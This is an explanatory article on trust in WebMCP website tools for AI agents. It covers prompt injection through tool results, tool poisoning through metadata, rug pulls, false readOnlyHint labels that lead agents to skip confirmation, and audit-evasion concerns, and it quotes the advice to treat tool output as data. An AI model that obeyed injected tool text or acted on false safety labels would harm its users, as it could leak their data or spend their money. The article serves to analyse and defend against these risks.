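# Trust between websites, browsers and AI agents: whom to believe about what a tool does

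## What is a website tool, and which parties handle it?

A website tool is a function that a web page offers to an AI agent, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes. A shop might offer one tool that searches its catalogue and another that looks up an order. Without such tools, an agent has to use a page roughly as a person does. It inspects the layout or a screenshot, guesses what each control is for, and imitates clicks and typing, so a renamed button or an unexpected pop-up can cause mistakes. With a tool, the agent sends structured inputs to code that the site's developers wrote for that task and gets structured data back.

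The site that writes a tool's code also writes its description, and an agent chooses tools largely by their descriptions. A false description can do real damage because the agent often acts in an account its user is already signed in to. No single party is well placed to judge whether a description is true, because the browser, the user, the agent's maker and the other companies whose code runs on the page each have different information about the tool.

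### Agents, models and MCP

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot press a button or place an order by itself. The agent is the software that gathers text for the model to read, runs the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model's context is all the text it has available at a given moment, which may include the user's request, earlier conversation, tool descriptions and material from several websites. An agent can be part of the browser, a browser extension, or a feature of the web page itself.

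The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common protocol agents use to call tools on servers, and it needs no open web page. WebMCP moves the tools into the page. It is a draft browser interface that Microsoft and Google are developing together at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. Brosset (2026), a member of Microsoft's Edge browser team, divides MCP into three layers: "primitives" such as tools, the data layer that governs how client and server communicate, and the transport that moves the messages. WebMCP covers only the primitives. A WebMCP tool looks almost exactly like an MCP tool, but the page's developer just writes a JavaScript function and the browser handles the protocol, which also lets it enforce the web's security rules.

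An MCP server can serve an agent at any hour, but a WebMCP tool disappears when the user closes the page, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* points out. According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the draft, developers who use a server must also duplicate the user's login and state on a back end. A tool in the page uses the session already there.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

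Browsers have long separated sites that do not trust each other by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. The addresses `https://shop.example/cart` and `https://shop.example/orders` share an origin because only the path differs. The addresses `https://shop.example` and `https://pay.shop.example` have different origins because the hosts differ, even if one company runs both. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read another origin's data, so a shop's code in one tab cannot read the bank balance in another.

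An origin identifies the page's address, however, not who wrote the code on the page. Most commercial sites load third-party scripts, such as a chat widget or an analytics counter from another company, and those scripts run with the origin of the site that loaded them. The browser therefore treats a chat company's script on `https://shop.example` as shop.example code. But an iframe, which is a page embedded within another page, keeps the origin of its own address.

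WebMCP builds on these rules. Top-level pages and same-origin frames may register tools by default, while an iframe from another origin may do so only if the surrounding page grants permission (Google, 2026). Pages can also read one another's tools. Across origins, the page that registers a tool must name the origins that may see it, and the page requesting the tool must name the origin that registered it.

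### One call on shop.example

Suppose a user has signed in at an invented shop, shop.example, and asks an agent in the browser where order 1182 has got to. When the page loaded, its script had already registered a tool:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'order_status',
  description: 'Returns the delivery status of one of the customer\'s orders.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
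    properties: { orderNumber: { type: 'string' } },
    required: ['orderNumber']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ orderNumber }) => {
    const reply = await fetch('/orders/' + encodeURIComponent(orderNumber));
    return await reply.text();
  }
});
```

Everything above the `execute` line is tool metadata, which an agent reads before it calls the tool. The metadata includes hints such as `readOnlyHint`. Hints are labels that the publisher attaches, and nothing forces them to be true. The `execute` part is the code that will run.

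The browser makes some checks when a page registers a tool. Under the April 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification, registration fails if the page already has a tool of that name, if the name or description is empty, or if the name is longer than 128 characters or contains characters outside a small set of letters, digits and punctuation. The input schema must also convert cleanly to text. These checks cover only form, and none compares the description with what the tool's function does.

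Next, the agent asks the browser which tools the page has. According to Google's current developer documentation, *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), a page or extension that makes this request gets an alphabetical list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, title, description, input schema and hints, along with its origin and a reference to the window it came from. The publisher wrote the descriptive fields, and the browser supplies the origin and window. The entry doesn't include the function's code, so a model working from this list chooses between tools without seeing what they do.

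The list can also change while the user is on the site, because pages add and withdraw tools as their state changes. The browser fires an event when they do. Some pages fetch their tool definitions from a server after loading. From Chrome 160, such a page can request that agents wait up to ten seconds for the list to be ready before reading it.

The agent now places the metadata in the model's context beside the user's question. The model compares the user's sentence with the shop's, judges that they fit, and produces a request to call `order_status` with the order number 1182.

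The browser then passes the input to the page's function, which runs like any other script in the page. In the example, the function sends a request to shop.example and the browser attaches the user's cookies, so the shop's server answers as it would if the customer had clicked on the order. Site owners therefore need no separate login system for agents, which is much of WebMCP's appeal to them. It also means that a tool can reach whatever the page's own code can reach in that account. Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, the documentation for a large live deployment, states that its tools accept no authentication tokens as inputs because the shopper's page, session and checkout state already determine what each tool can do.

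Finally, the function returns its text, the agent adds it to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or picks another tool. From Chrome 159, a publisher can declare the expected structure of a result, and an agent can reject a result that does not match, but this check would not catch a wrong delivery date in the right format.

Older code samples for the same steps start from `navigator.modelContext`, and even older ones from `window.agent`. Klepper and Beaufort use `document.modelContext` throughout the version of 26 November 2026. Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186*, an entry in the Firefox bug tracker, brings in a change titled "Remove navigator.modelContext" to the tests that browser makers share.

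A site can also make a tool without writing any JavaScript. The method above is the imperative one; in the declarative method the developer annotates an ordinary HTML form:

```html
<form action="/search" toolname="search_products"
      tooldescription="Searches the shop's catalogue.">
  <input name="q" toolparamdescription="Words to look for">
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
```

With the declarative method, the browser builds the tool definition and input schema from a form, as *What Is WebMCP?* describes, and a call fills in that form. This is far less work than the imperative method for a site that already has a good search form. The declarative method is also less settled. The April draft's section on forms was only a note to be completed, and in November the unofficial guide still described the method as a variant under exploration. An imperative tool can run any code the page could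 run, whether or not the page shows the user a matching button.

### Prompt injection

A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the returned data all as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only information. Prompt injection exploits this: someone places text in data that the model will read, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, a product review on shop.example might include a command addressed to AI assistants. If a catalogue tool returns that review, the agent could start a task that neither the user nor the shop asked for.

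A website tool can pass malicious text to the model in a result, as in the review, or in its metadata. Putting it in the metadata is known as tool poisoning, and the text reaches the model before the agent has called any tool. Search Engine Journal, in an August 2026 survey of WebMCP's progress, reports that Chrome's security guidance names both routes, and adds that agents reading ordinary web pages run the same underlying risk. The likely harm is theft of information. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the proposal to test WebMCP in Chrome, warns that an exploited agent can send sensitive information from its context to an attacker, and leaves the safeguards to the agent's developers. Shopify tells those developers to treat merchant and third-party text in tool responses as data and not as instructions. This is sound advice, but models sometimes fail to distinguish the two.

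### The parties to a call

The publisher is the website, or the script on its page, that registers a tool. In the simplest case, the site's own developers wrote the tool and its description, but current deployments are often more complicated. For example, Shopify supplies the tools and their descriptions for every storefront built on Liquid, its template system, so a merchant's site may contain text for agents that nobody at the shop wrote.

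Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* describes a developer preview from Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors. When the site owner turns the feature on, Cloudflare inserts one line into each page on its way to the visitor. The line loads a script from an address on the site's own origin, and the script registers the tools. If the site already runs an MCP server, the script copies the tools' names, descriptions and schemas from it. The team behind the server might therefore write a tool's wording and Cloudflare's script might register it, while the tool's origin is shop.example.

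Site owners knowingly choose Cloudflare's and Shopify's services. A third-party script, such as the chat widget on shop.example, can also register a tool without the shop noticing, and that tool has the same origin as the shop's own.

The browser keeps the list of tools, attaches the origin, applies the permission rules and carries the call to the page. The agent company writes the software that controls what enters the context and which actions need a person's consent, and it selects the model that chooses which tools to call. One firm or several can fill these roles. OpenAI supplies the browser, the agent and the model when ChatGPT uses a tool in its desktop app. Google's example extension runs in Chrome and sends prompts to a Gemini model by default, but a developer can switch it to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

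The last party is the user, who knows the task best but usually understands little of how the system works. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes an arrow in the address bar that lists the page's tools and turns blue while one is in use. ChatGPT users can also watch the page change, and they have to approve certain sensitive actions.

### Where WebMCP stands in late 2026

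WebMCP is in use on live sites but is not a standard. Its specification is a draft report from a W3C community group, which incubates ideas, and such a report has no formal endorsement. Minutes from W3C (2026) show that in June the group was moving the work to a working group, where formal standards are made, and was preparing to seek reviews on security, privacy and accessibility. The unofficial guide still listed WebMCP as a community group draft in November. The draft is still being revised, and Lumar, a company that checks whether sites are ready for AI agents, cites a revision dated 24 November.

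Chrome offers the interface through an origin trial, a time-limited programme for early access to experimental features (Google, 2026, announcement of 9 June). Chromium's developers approved the trial for versions 149 to 156 and tentatively planned a full launch for version 157. Versions 157 and 158 reached the public in November, according to Releasebot's *Google Chrome Updates & Release Notes*, but Google's documentation from the end of that month still describes WebMCP as an origin trial and subject to change. Edge has run its own trial, with an expiry date of 17 November according to Microsoft's *WebMCP*, and Brave has experimental support. Search Engine Journal's survey found Mozilla neutral and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, opposed.

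Adoption picked up in August 2026. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) announced the shop tools on 5 August, and Cloudflare's preview followed that month. On 25 August OpenAI added site tools to the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app. This browser is separate from the Atlas browser, which OpenAI had shut down on 9 August, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports.

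The tools have also quickly become more powerful. In August Shopify offered ten, and an agent could take the shopper only as far as the checkout. By late November its documentation listed 17, including one that replaces contact and payment details on eligible checkouts and one that places the order once the buyer confirms it. How much people use them is unclear. In August, Search Engine Journal found no figures from OpenAI or Shopify for tool calls, error rates or completed purchases.

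## What can each party know about what a tool does?

To trust the `order_status` tool on shop.example is to believe several separate claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others:

- who published the tool, which could be the shop, a company it hired, or another script on the page
- whether anyone has altered it since its publisher wrote it or a reviewer checked it
- what it does when an agent calls it, including effects the user never sees
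- what its publisher intends
- whether the text it returns is safe for a model to read

A tool that a shop publishes under its own name, and that nobody has altered, can still have a bug. A tool can also match its description exactly and still serve a purpose the user would object to. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a dress search that asks for age and location so that the site can profile an anonymous visitor. And an accurately described tool can return dangerous text, such as a product review that contains a prompt injection.

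The claim about behaviour has a more exact form. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool as a description paired with code, and compare the functions (Φ) and side effects (Ψ) that the description claims with the actual ones. A tool is inconsistent if

`Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act   or   Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim`

The tool must do exactly what its description promises and have no side effects that the description doesn't disclose. If `order_status` returned the right delivery date but also sent the order number to an advertising company, it would meet the first requirement but not the second.

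### What each party can observe

The publisher can know the most about what a tool does because it can read the code on its server as well as the code in the page. But its interests can differ from the user's, since a shop gains from a sale that the user might not have wanted. A shop using Cloudflare's or Shopify's tools may also never have read their code, and it doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. In the August meeting recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Yoav Weiss wanted sites to be able to learn which agents users were using and whether users had achieved what they were trying to do. The group left the question open.

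In W3C's threat model for the web, the browser mediates a page's access to the network and to storage. It can therefore record that `order_status` sent a request to shop.example, what came back and how the page changed. The browser also has the page's code, because it runs that code, but it can't observe what happens on the shop's server.

The model has only the tool's metadata before the call and the result after it, both as text. The agent software around the model can have more information, such as the origin that the browser supplied or a log of earlier calls, but the model can use it only if the software puts it into the context.

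The user knows the goal and can recognise some failures, such as when a confirmation email arrives for an order they never meant to place. Google (2026) argues that WebMCP tools run visibly on the page, so users come to trust that tasks are completed as expected. This visibility lets users check a cart that changes on the screen, but not a record that the shop keeps or sells.

| Claim | Publisher | Browser | Model | User |
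|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the tool | Knows its own tools, but perhaps not those of other scripts on its page | Knows the origin, not which company wrote the script | Has only what the text states | Can see the site's address |
| Whether anyone altered it | Can check its own records | Can compare it with an earlier copy, if it kept one | Cannot tell without an earlier copy | Usually cannot tell |
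| What it does when called | Can read page and server code, but may miss bugs and the workings of outside services | Can observe page code, requests and page changes, but not the server | Has the description, then the result | Sees visible results, sometimes days later |
| What the publisher intends | Knows, but may have reason to misstate it | Has no direct evidence | Has only the stated purpose | Can judge by reputation and past dealings |
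| Whether the output is safe to read | Knows its own text, but not always what customers or partners wrote | Can pass on or scan the text, but cannot predict how a model will respond | Has to read the text to judge it, and may follow it | Rarely sees the raw text |

The publisher knows the most about how a tool behaves, but is also the party whose word is in doubt. An obvious response is to have somebody else check the code.

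### Why inspecting the code does not settle behaviour

Reading code does find many false descriptions. Shi and colleagues built a checker that gathers a tool's main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, in a separate prompt, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt decides. The checker flagged 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools on 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and another 2,170 tools had no description.

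The checker is usually right but misses some inconsistent tools. Human reviewers examined 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and disagreed with it on 13, five of which it had passed. If the error rate among the passed tools holds for the other 15,000 or so that it passed, the checker missed nearly 400 inconsistent tools there.

Websites are harder to check because much of what a tool does happens on servers that outsiders can't see. Anyone who reads the `order_status` function can see that it sends a request to `/orders/1182` and returns the reply. But the function would look the same if the shop's server also cancelled the order, or told a partner that the customer had asked about it. To rule this out, an auditor would need access to the server and to every outside service it calls.

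A page can also register different tools on each visit. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) records Huang telling the WebMCP group in December 2025 that because registration is dynamic, there was "no way for tools to be checked". Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server earns trust or passes a review, then maliciously changes what it does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes cases where the attacker adds a backdoor to the code but leaves the tool's interface unchanged.

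Version records are a limited guide to what a tool does. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions in a registry of MCP servers and found that the registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions themselves, so it does not record changes in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same inputs to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools came to give different responses while every recorded server version stayed the same. Tests from the first week were then no longer a good guide to these tools' responses, even if their code had not changed, since a tool may draw on an outside service that changes. Testing can also produce false changes. The raw count was ten tools, but three of those changes came from the researchers' own test set-up.

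Tools also change for ordinary reasons. An earlier copy of Shopify's *WebMCP tools* describes `update_cart` as a tool that adds items, changes quantities or removes items, and offers options when a request is ambiguous. According to the current version, the tool sets the cart to the lines the agent sends and removes any line not listed. An agent still working from the earlier description might send one new item and empty the rest of the cart. Shopify published the new wording and deceived nobody, but an assessment of the old `update_cart` would have been useless for the new one.

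Finally, a site can treat a tester differently from a customer. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum on a website built for the study. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were enough to distinguish the agents from the people and from one another. The study did not look for sites that exploit this. Direct tool calls also involve less typing and scrolling than ordinary browsing, so agents making them may be harder to recognise this way. Still, a dishonest publisher that recognised an auditor's software could behave well during the audit. Monitoring a tool at run time avoids this problem for effects in the browser, but not for effects on the server.

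### The missing guarantee

The WebMCP group had acknowledged this gap in its security and privacy document by November 2025: "There is no guarantee that the WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Jones (2025) quoted the sentence that month in a comment to W3C's security interest group and called for a separate layer to test a tool's intent against its results. WebKit later cited nearly the same words from the specification when it argued against the proposal (hidde.blog, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

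In the draft of *WebMCP*, the browser checks only the form of a tool's description. A tool definition also has no field for a version or the publisher's name. A stricter draft could add these fields, but it could not let a browser determine what an arbitrary function does and everything it triggers on a server.

The web has never offered this guarantee. A button marked "Cancel" can submit a form, yet people use buttons every day. Phone app descriptions can also be wrong, but Shi and colleagues argue that a person reading one can make up for its faults with experience and context, whereas an agent uses a tool's description directly to plan and act. This difference is one of degree, since an agent can also read the surrounding page or ask its user. The admission is also not evidence that many sites lie. The 9.93% figure comes from MCP servers, and shops that depend on repeat customers may well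 be more careful.

### Who is at fault for finalizeCart?

Huang, who works at Microsoft, presented an example in November 2025 that involves no attacker. A shopping site offers a tool called `finalizeCart`. The user only wants to review the final cart, but the agent calls the tool and the shop places an order. "Finalize" could have meant reviewing the cart or placing the order. Huang calls the result a "tri-party ambiguity" and asks whether the agent should be held responsible for failing to infer the right meaning, or the site for failing to make it clear.

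The name alone cannot settle this, so the answer depends on the description that came with it. If the description was "Places the order and charges the saved card", the site was clear and the agent chose badly. If it was "Shows the final contents of the cart", the site made a false statement and the agent had reason to rely on it. A description such as "Finalizes the customer's cart" is harder to judge because it could mean either.

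In the hard case the site bears more of the blame, because it knew which meaning was true and could have fixed the problem with a few words. Shopify has a separate tool for each step: `get_cart` returns the contents, `proceed_to_checkout` takes the shopper to the checkout page, and only `complete_checkout` places the order. A site does have some defence, since a small shop could hardly test its wording with every browser agent on the market. Huang asks whether a site must test across different agents, and perhaps across languages.

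The agent is also at fault if it relied on a guess to take a step that might cost money. Google advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise, and to build in requests for confirmation. An agent that followed this advice would have asked before calling `finalizeCart`. The user is least at fault, having made a reasonable request without seeing the tool's name or code, but that changes if the user approved a prompt that plainly mentioned a purchase. The party at fault may still not be the one that pays. Jones expected to be the one who paid for an agent's unwanted order, not the shop or the agent's supplier.

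Huang says in a slide footnote that this is not really a security concern. That is fair if everyone is honest, but a dishonest shop could deliberately choose a vague name and then blame the agent for misreading it.

### Ambiguity, error and deceit

When a description is ambiguous, the publisher wants agents to understand it and only needs to write it more clearly. Google (2026) recommends self-explanatory wording, such as calling a shipping option "Express" instead of using a numeric code. Developers can then test the wording. In an example from Google's *Evals for WebMCP*, the prompt "I'd like a small pizza" should lead the model to call `set_pizza_size` with the value "Small", and any other response fails the test. A shop could test `finalizeCart` the same way, using a prompt from a user who wants to review the cart.

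An error is a clear description that is false. Better tests of the wording would not catch it, because the model would still pick the tool whose description fits the request. In Shi and colleagues' collection, one tool was described as giving local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. The remedy is to compare the description with the code and to update both together. An honest publisher can do this best because it has the server code. There may also be less work than the totals suggest, because about 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and the most common fault was a description that listed functions missing from the code.

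These remedies fail against deceit, because a publisher that means to mislead will write clear descriptions, pass its own tests and show an auditor harmless code. Protection has to come from parties the publisher does not control. Shi and colleagues recommend that the software calling a tool isolate risky tools, restrict where data can go, and ask for confirmation before consequential actions. For a website tool, these measures can keep data away from the site or prevent a purchase, but they cannot control what the site's server does with data it has already received.

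An agent often cannot tell why a tool's description is wrong. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool whose description said the user would have to approve each order, but whose code sent orders straight to the exchange. The developer may have planned the approval step and never built it, removed it and forgotten to update the description, or lied. The code is the same in each case, so an agent about to trade with someone's money does better to get that person's approval itself than to try to work out the developer's motive.

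## Can an agent rely on a tool's own safety labels?

A hint such as `readOnlyHint: true` is the publisher's own claim about how risky a tool is. Software can apply a fixed rule to it, such as skipping a confirmation, without relying on the model's judgement. But a publisher that would write a false description can also set a false hint, so an agent needs a way to decide which hints to act on.

### The three WebMCP hints

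Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, recommends three hints to people who build WebMCP tools. The `order_status` tool on shop.example has one of them, `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool that does not change state (stored information such as a cart, an order or an account setting). An agent that follows the companion guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) assumes that a tool changes state unless told otherwise, so setting this hint can be enough to remove a confirmation prompt. This spares the user a pointless question if the hint is true, but if `order_status` actually cancelled the order, the user would lose the chance to stop it.

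`untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output may include text from outsiders. Chromium (2026) gives user-generated content and third-party data as examples, so a catalogue tool that returns customer reviews should have it. The agent can then use spotlighting, which means wrapping the output in markers or encoding it, with a standing instruction that the model treat everything inside as data. This reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not remove it, since an attacker may guess the closing marker or the model may follow the text anyway. Google's sample instruction treats all WebMCP output as untrusted, whether or not the tool has the hint, so an agent that uses this approach loses little if a site leaves the hint off.

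The newest hint, `consequentialHint`, marks a tool with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm. The WebMCP group had trouble deciding what the hint should mark. According to W3C's minutes from May 2026, Johann Hofmann leaned towards "reversible" actions, which would distinguish drafting an email from sending one. But Hofmann also noted that someone can delete a calendar event after the guests may already have seen the invitation. Huang worried that developers would apply "consequential" too loosely. The group agreed only to identify use cases, but Google's guidance included `consequentialHint` by 1 September.

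According to W3C's minutes, the group resolved in August to add a debugging hint to distinguish tools for developers from tools for users.

A tool can have several hints at once. Ora (2026), a service that audits websites' tools, found both `readOnlyHint` and `untrustedContentHint` on OpenAI's tool for searching its developer documentation. The two are compatible because a search can leave the site unchanged and still bring hostile text into the agent's context.

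### MCP's hints and its rule on trust

MCP has had hints since March 2025 and shares `readOnlyHint` with WebMCP. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind MCP, describes four that bear on risk:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning before the call |
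| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The default for every hint is the cautious value. A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no hints as one that may delete things, may be unsafe to call twice and may bring in outside text. Many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

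WebMCP's other two hints, `consequentialHint` and `untrustedContentHint`, partly overlap with MCP's `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, respectively. At the May meeting, Huang argued that `openWorldHint` makes no sense on the web because the web is always an open world. Benjamin VanderSloot disagreed and gave adding an item to a shopping cart as a counterexample.

MCP's specification requires clients to treat a tool's safety labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The labels' designers had doubts about them from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification calls every label a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

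This rule only works if the client knows which servers to trust. A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to trust them. Most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it, which is weak evidence that the server is honest, though someone did at least choose to install it. On the web there is no installation, and a user can reach an unfamiliar shop by following one link.

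Google's advice to agent builders also doesn't limit reliance on `readOnlyHint` to trusted sites, although the same page warns that sites may hide instructions in tool definitions. MCP's rule is safer for a browser agent because it would not let the agent skip a confirmation based only on an unknown shop's `readOnlyHint`.

### Which labels are safe to believe?

An agent can act on a label that calls for more caution even if it distrusts the site, because a false one does little harm. If a site sets `consequentialHint` on a tool that only shows opening hours, an agent that relies on the hint asks the user one unnecessary question. But if a site sets `readOnlyHint` on a tool that places an order, an agent that relies on the hint may spend the user's money. A deceptive site would therefore choose a label that calls for less caution.

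A missing label can also make an agent less cautious. A malicious site has no reason to set `untrustedContentHint` on a tool that returns injected instructions, so an agent that treats all unlabelled output as safe has no protection from that tool. MCP's cautious defaults address this problem.

Extra caution can lead to constant prompts, which users may stop reading. VanderSloot also warned that an abusive site could repeatedly ask the user for interaction. However, an agent can limit how often a site interrupts its user, while it often can't reverse a purchase.

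Some invented numbers illustrate how little a reassuring label reveals about a publisher's honesty. Suppose that 1% of tools are malicious and that all of these have the read-only label, as do 60% of honest tools. Out of 10,000 tools, 100 malicious ones and 5,940 honest ones then have the label. The probability that a labelled tool is malicious is

`100 / (100 + 5,940) ≈ 1.7%`

Before seeing the label, the agent would have put the probability that the tool is malicious at 1%. The label raises that probability slightly because it is more common among malicious tools than among honest ones. If it were equally common in both groups, the agent would learn nothing from it about the tool's honesty. The label could reassure the agent only if malicious tools had it less often, and a deceptive developer has no reason to omit it, since adding it takes one line of code.

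The same numbers can also be used to defend labels. If honest publishers label all their read-only tools and no others, and every malicious tool changes something, then 98% of the labelled tools are read-only, compared with 59% of all tools. So if most publishers are honest, the label is strong evidence that a tool is read-only, though it is no evidence that the tool's publisher is honest.

Whether a 1.7% risk is acceptable depends on what the user could lose. It may be fine for a product search in a shop where the user has no account, but far too high for a tool that can reach a bank balance. The figure is also a share of tools, not calls, so the risk per call would be higher if attackers attracted more than their share of agents.

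A tool can be unsafe even if its `readOnlyHint` is accurate. The dress search in Huang's example could collect the user's age and location through its inputs without changing the cart or the account. Google warns site owners that a read-only tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` can reveal information about a user to any other site allowed to call it. The danger can also depend on the agent's other tools. Model Context Protocol gives the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

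### What labels do for honest sites

Labels are mostly useful for preventing accidents. If the shop in the `finalizeCart` example had set `consequentialHint`, an agent that followed the hint would have asked the user before calling the tool, regardless of how the model interpreted the word "finalize".

A clearer description might have had the same effect, and Dominic Farolino suggested at the May meeting that descriptions could carry such warnings. Hofmann objected that hints are meant for the browser or agent, not the model. The browser or agent can use them in fixed rules, such as withholding certain tools from the model, because developers trust the model less. Hofmann also wanted simpler agents, from developers without the resources of a large technology company, to be able to follow the rules.

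In Huang's example of such a rule, an agent doing research could keep only the site's tools that have `readOnlyHint`. This would stop the agent from calling an honest shop's checkout tool by mistake, but it would let through a malicious tool with a false hint. GitHub's MCP server has a similar read-only mode in production, which about 17% of its users turn on, according to Model Context Protocol.

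An agent can also use labels without depending on them. OpenAI says ChatGPT's address-bar menu shows whether a site's tools can read information or make changes. If this display relies on the site's own hints, users may mistake the publisher's claim for OpenAI's judgement. But Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT also reviews each tool call for safety and asks for confirmation before actions such as purchases, deletions and messages. A confirmation prompt based on the type of action still works when `readOnlyHint` is wrong, provided the agent recognises that the call is, for example, a purchase.

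The Model Context Protocol similarly advises client developers to use hints from untrusted servers to improve the interface, and to rely on fixed controls for guarantees. For example, a network restriction can stop a tool from sending data to an outside address even if the tool's hints are false.

### HTTP's safe requests and Google Web Accelerator

The web has had something like a read-only label for decades. Browsers communicate with websites through HTTP, a protocol with several kinds of request. A browser sends a GET request when the user follows a link, and often a POST request when the user submits a form. The HTTP standard in force in 2005 said that GET requests should only retrieve information and should be considered "safe". Browsers could then treat other requests differently and warn users that those requests might have consequences.

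In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made pages load faster by fetching them before the user clicked on their links. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the software company 37signals' blog, Signal v. Noise, describes how users of the company's Backpack application reported that their pages were disappearing. The company concluded that the accelerator was following "delete" links inside users' accounts. Following a link sent a GET request, and the site responded by deleting the page. The post also warned that an "Are you sure?" prompt written in JavaScript would not help, because the accelerator ignored it. In response, 37signals blocked prefetch requests.

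The extent of the damage is uncertain. One commenter on the post reported losing important sales leads from a company database, but others tested the accelerator on their own sites and could not get it to delete anything. Another suspected that the accelerator was storing pages wrongly and showing them to the wrong users, who then clicked the delete links themselves. This explanation is plausible because Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported complaints that the accelerator delivered pages under other users' logins.

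Developers also disagreed about who was at fault. Some commenters blamed any site that let a GET request delete data. David Heinemeier Hansson replied that logins had always kept automated crawlers away from such links, and that Google had ignored how people built web applications. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that the standard's wording was "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions for valid reasons.

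Sites had broken the convention without anyone lying, and this did little harm until software, rather than people, did the clicking and relied on the convention. A mistaken `readOnlyHint` could likewise go unnoticed until an agent uses it to skip a prompt. A site's own confirmation box could also fail, as in 2005, if it appears only when someone clicks a button and the tool calls the code behind the button directly.

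The comparison is weaker for careless developers. In 2005, an ordinary "delete" link sent a "safe" request by default. A WebMCP developer who gives safety no thought will probably leave `readOnlyHint` off, and a cautious agent will then ask the user. The accelerator also followed links unrelated to what the user wanted, whereas an agent normally calls a tool because it seems to fit the task.

### P3P and the reward for a reassuring label

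The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard published in 2002, let websites declare their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. A site could send a short version, called a compact policy, as a string of codes with a cookie. For example, `NOI` meant that the site kept no information that identified the user.

Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used these policies to filter cookies. By default, the browser rejected a third-party cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the site disclosed in its policy that it used the cookie to collect identifying information without giving users a choice. Sites therefore had a reason to send a policy that would get their cookies accepted.

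*Token Attempt*, a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University study by Leon, Cranor and colleagues, examined how accurate these declarations were. The researchers assembled 55,636 web addresses, mostly from the cache of a privacy-focused search engine. They added the 100 most-visited sites, a group of online advertisers, and sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. In August 2010 they collected compact policies from 33,139 of these addresses and used scripts to check for invalid codes, missing codes and codes that contradicted each other.

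The scripts found errors in 11,176 policies, or 33.7%. The rate by domain was lower, at 23.7%, because some companies repeated the same errors across many sites. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's policy consisted of a single invalid code, `AMZN`. Internet Explorer would still have accepted the cookies in about 98% of the faulty cases, because it checked only for objectionable combinations of codes and ignored invalid or missing ones.

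Many sites had copied their policies. A Microsoft support page recommended an invalid policy of three codes as a fix for a cookie problem, and the researchers found it 2,756 times, nearly a quarter of all the faulty policies. A blog post recommended a different string to get cookies past any privacy setting. That string passed all the scripts' checks and appeared 4,360 times. The researchers looked by hand at 30 sites that used it and could find no readable privacy policy on 15. None of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the string.

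The scripts counted a typing mistake as an error but could not detect a well-formed policy that was false, so the 33.7% figure does not measure how many sites lied. The sample was also not random. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from sites trying to avoid cookie filtering without considering accuracy. The copied strings and made-up codes support this conclusion, though the scripts could not establish what any particular site intended.

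P3P is a closer precedent than HTTP for deliberate misuse, because the browser rewarded sites for a declaration it did not check. If agents skip confirmations for tools with `readOnlyHint`, a shop that loses sales when users are asked to confirm has a similar reason to set the hint falsely. A mistaken hint could also affect all of Shopify's Liquid storefronts at once, since they share the same tools, though a single correction could fix them all.

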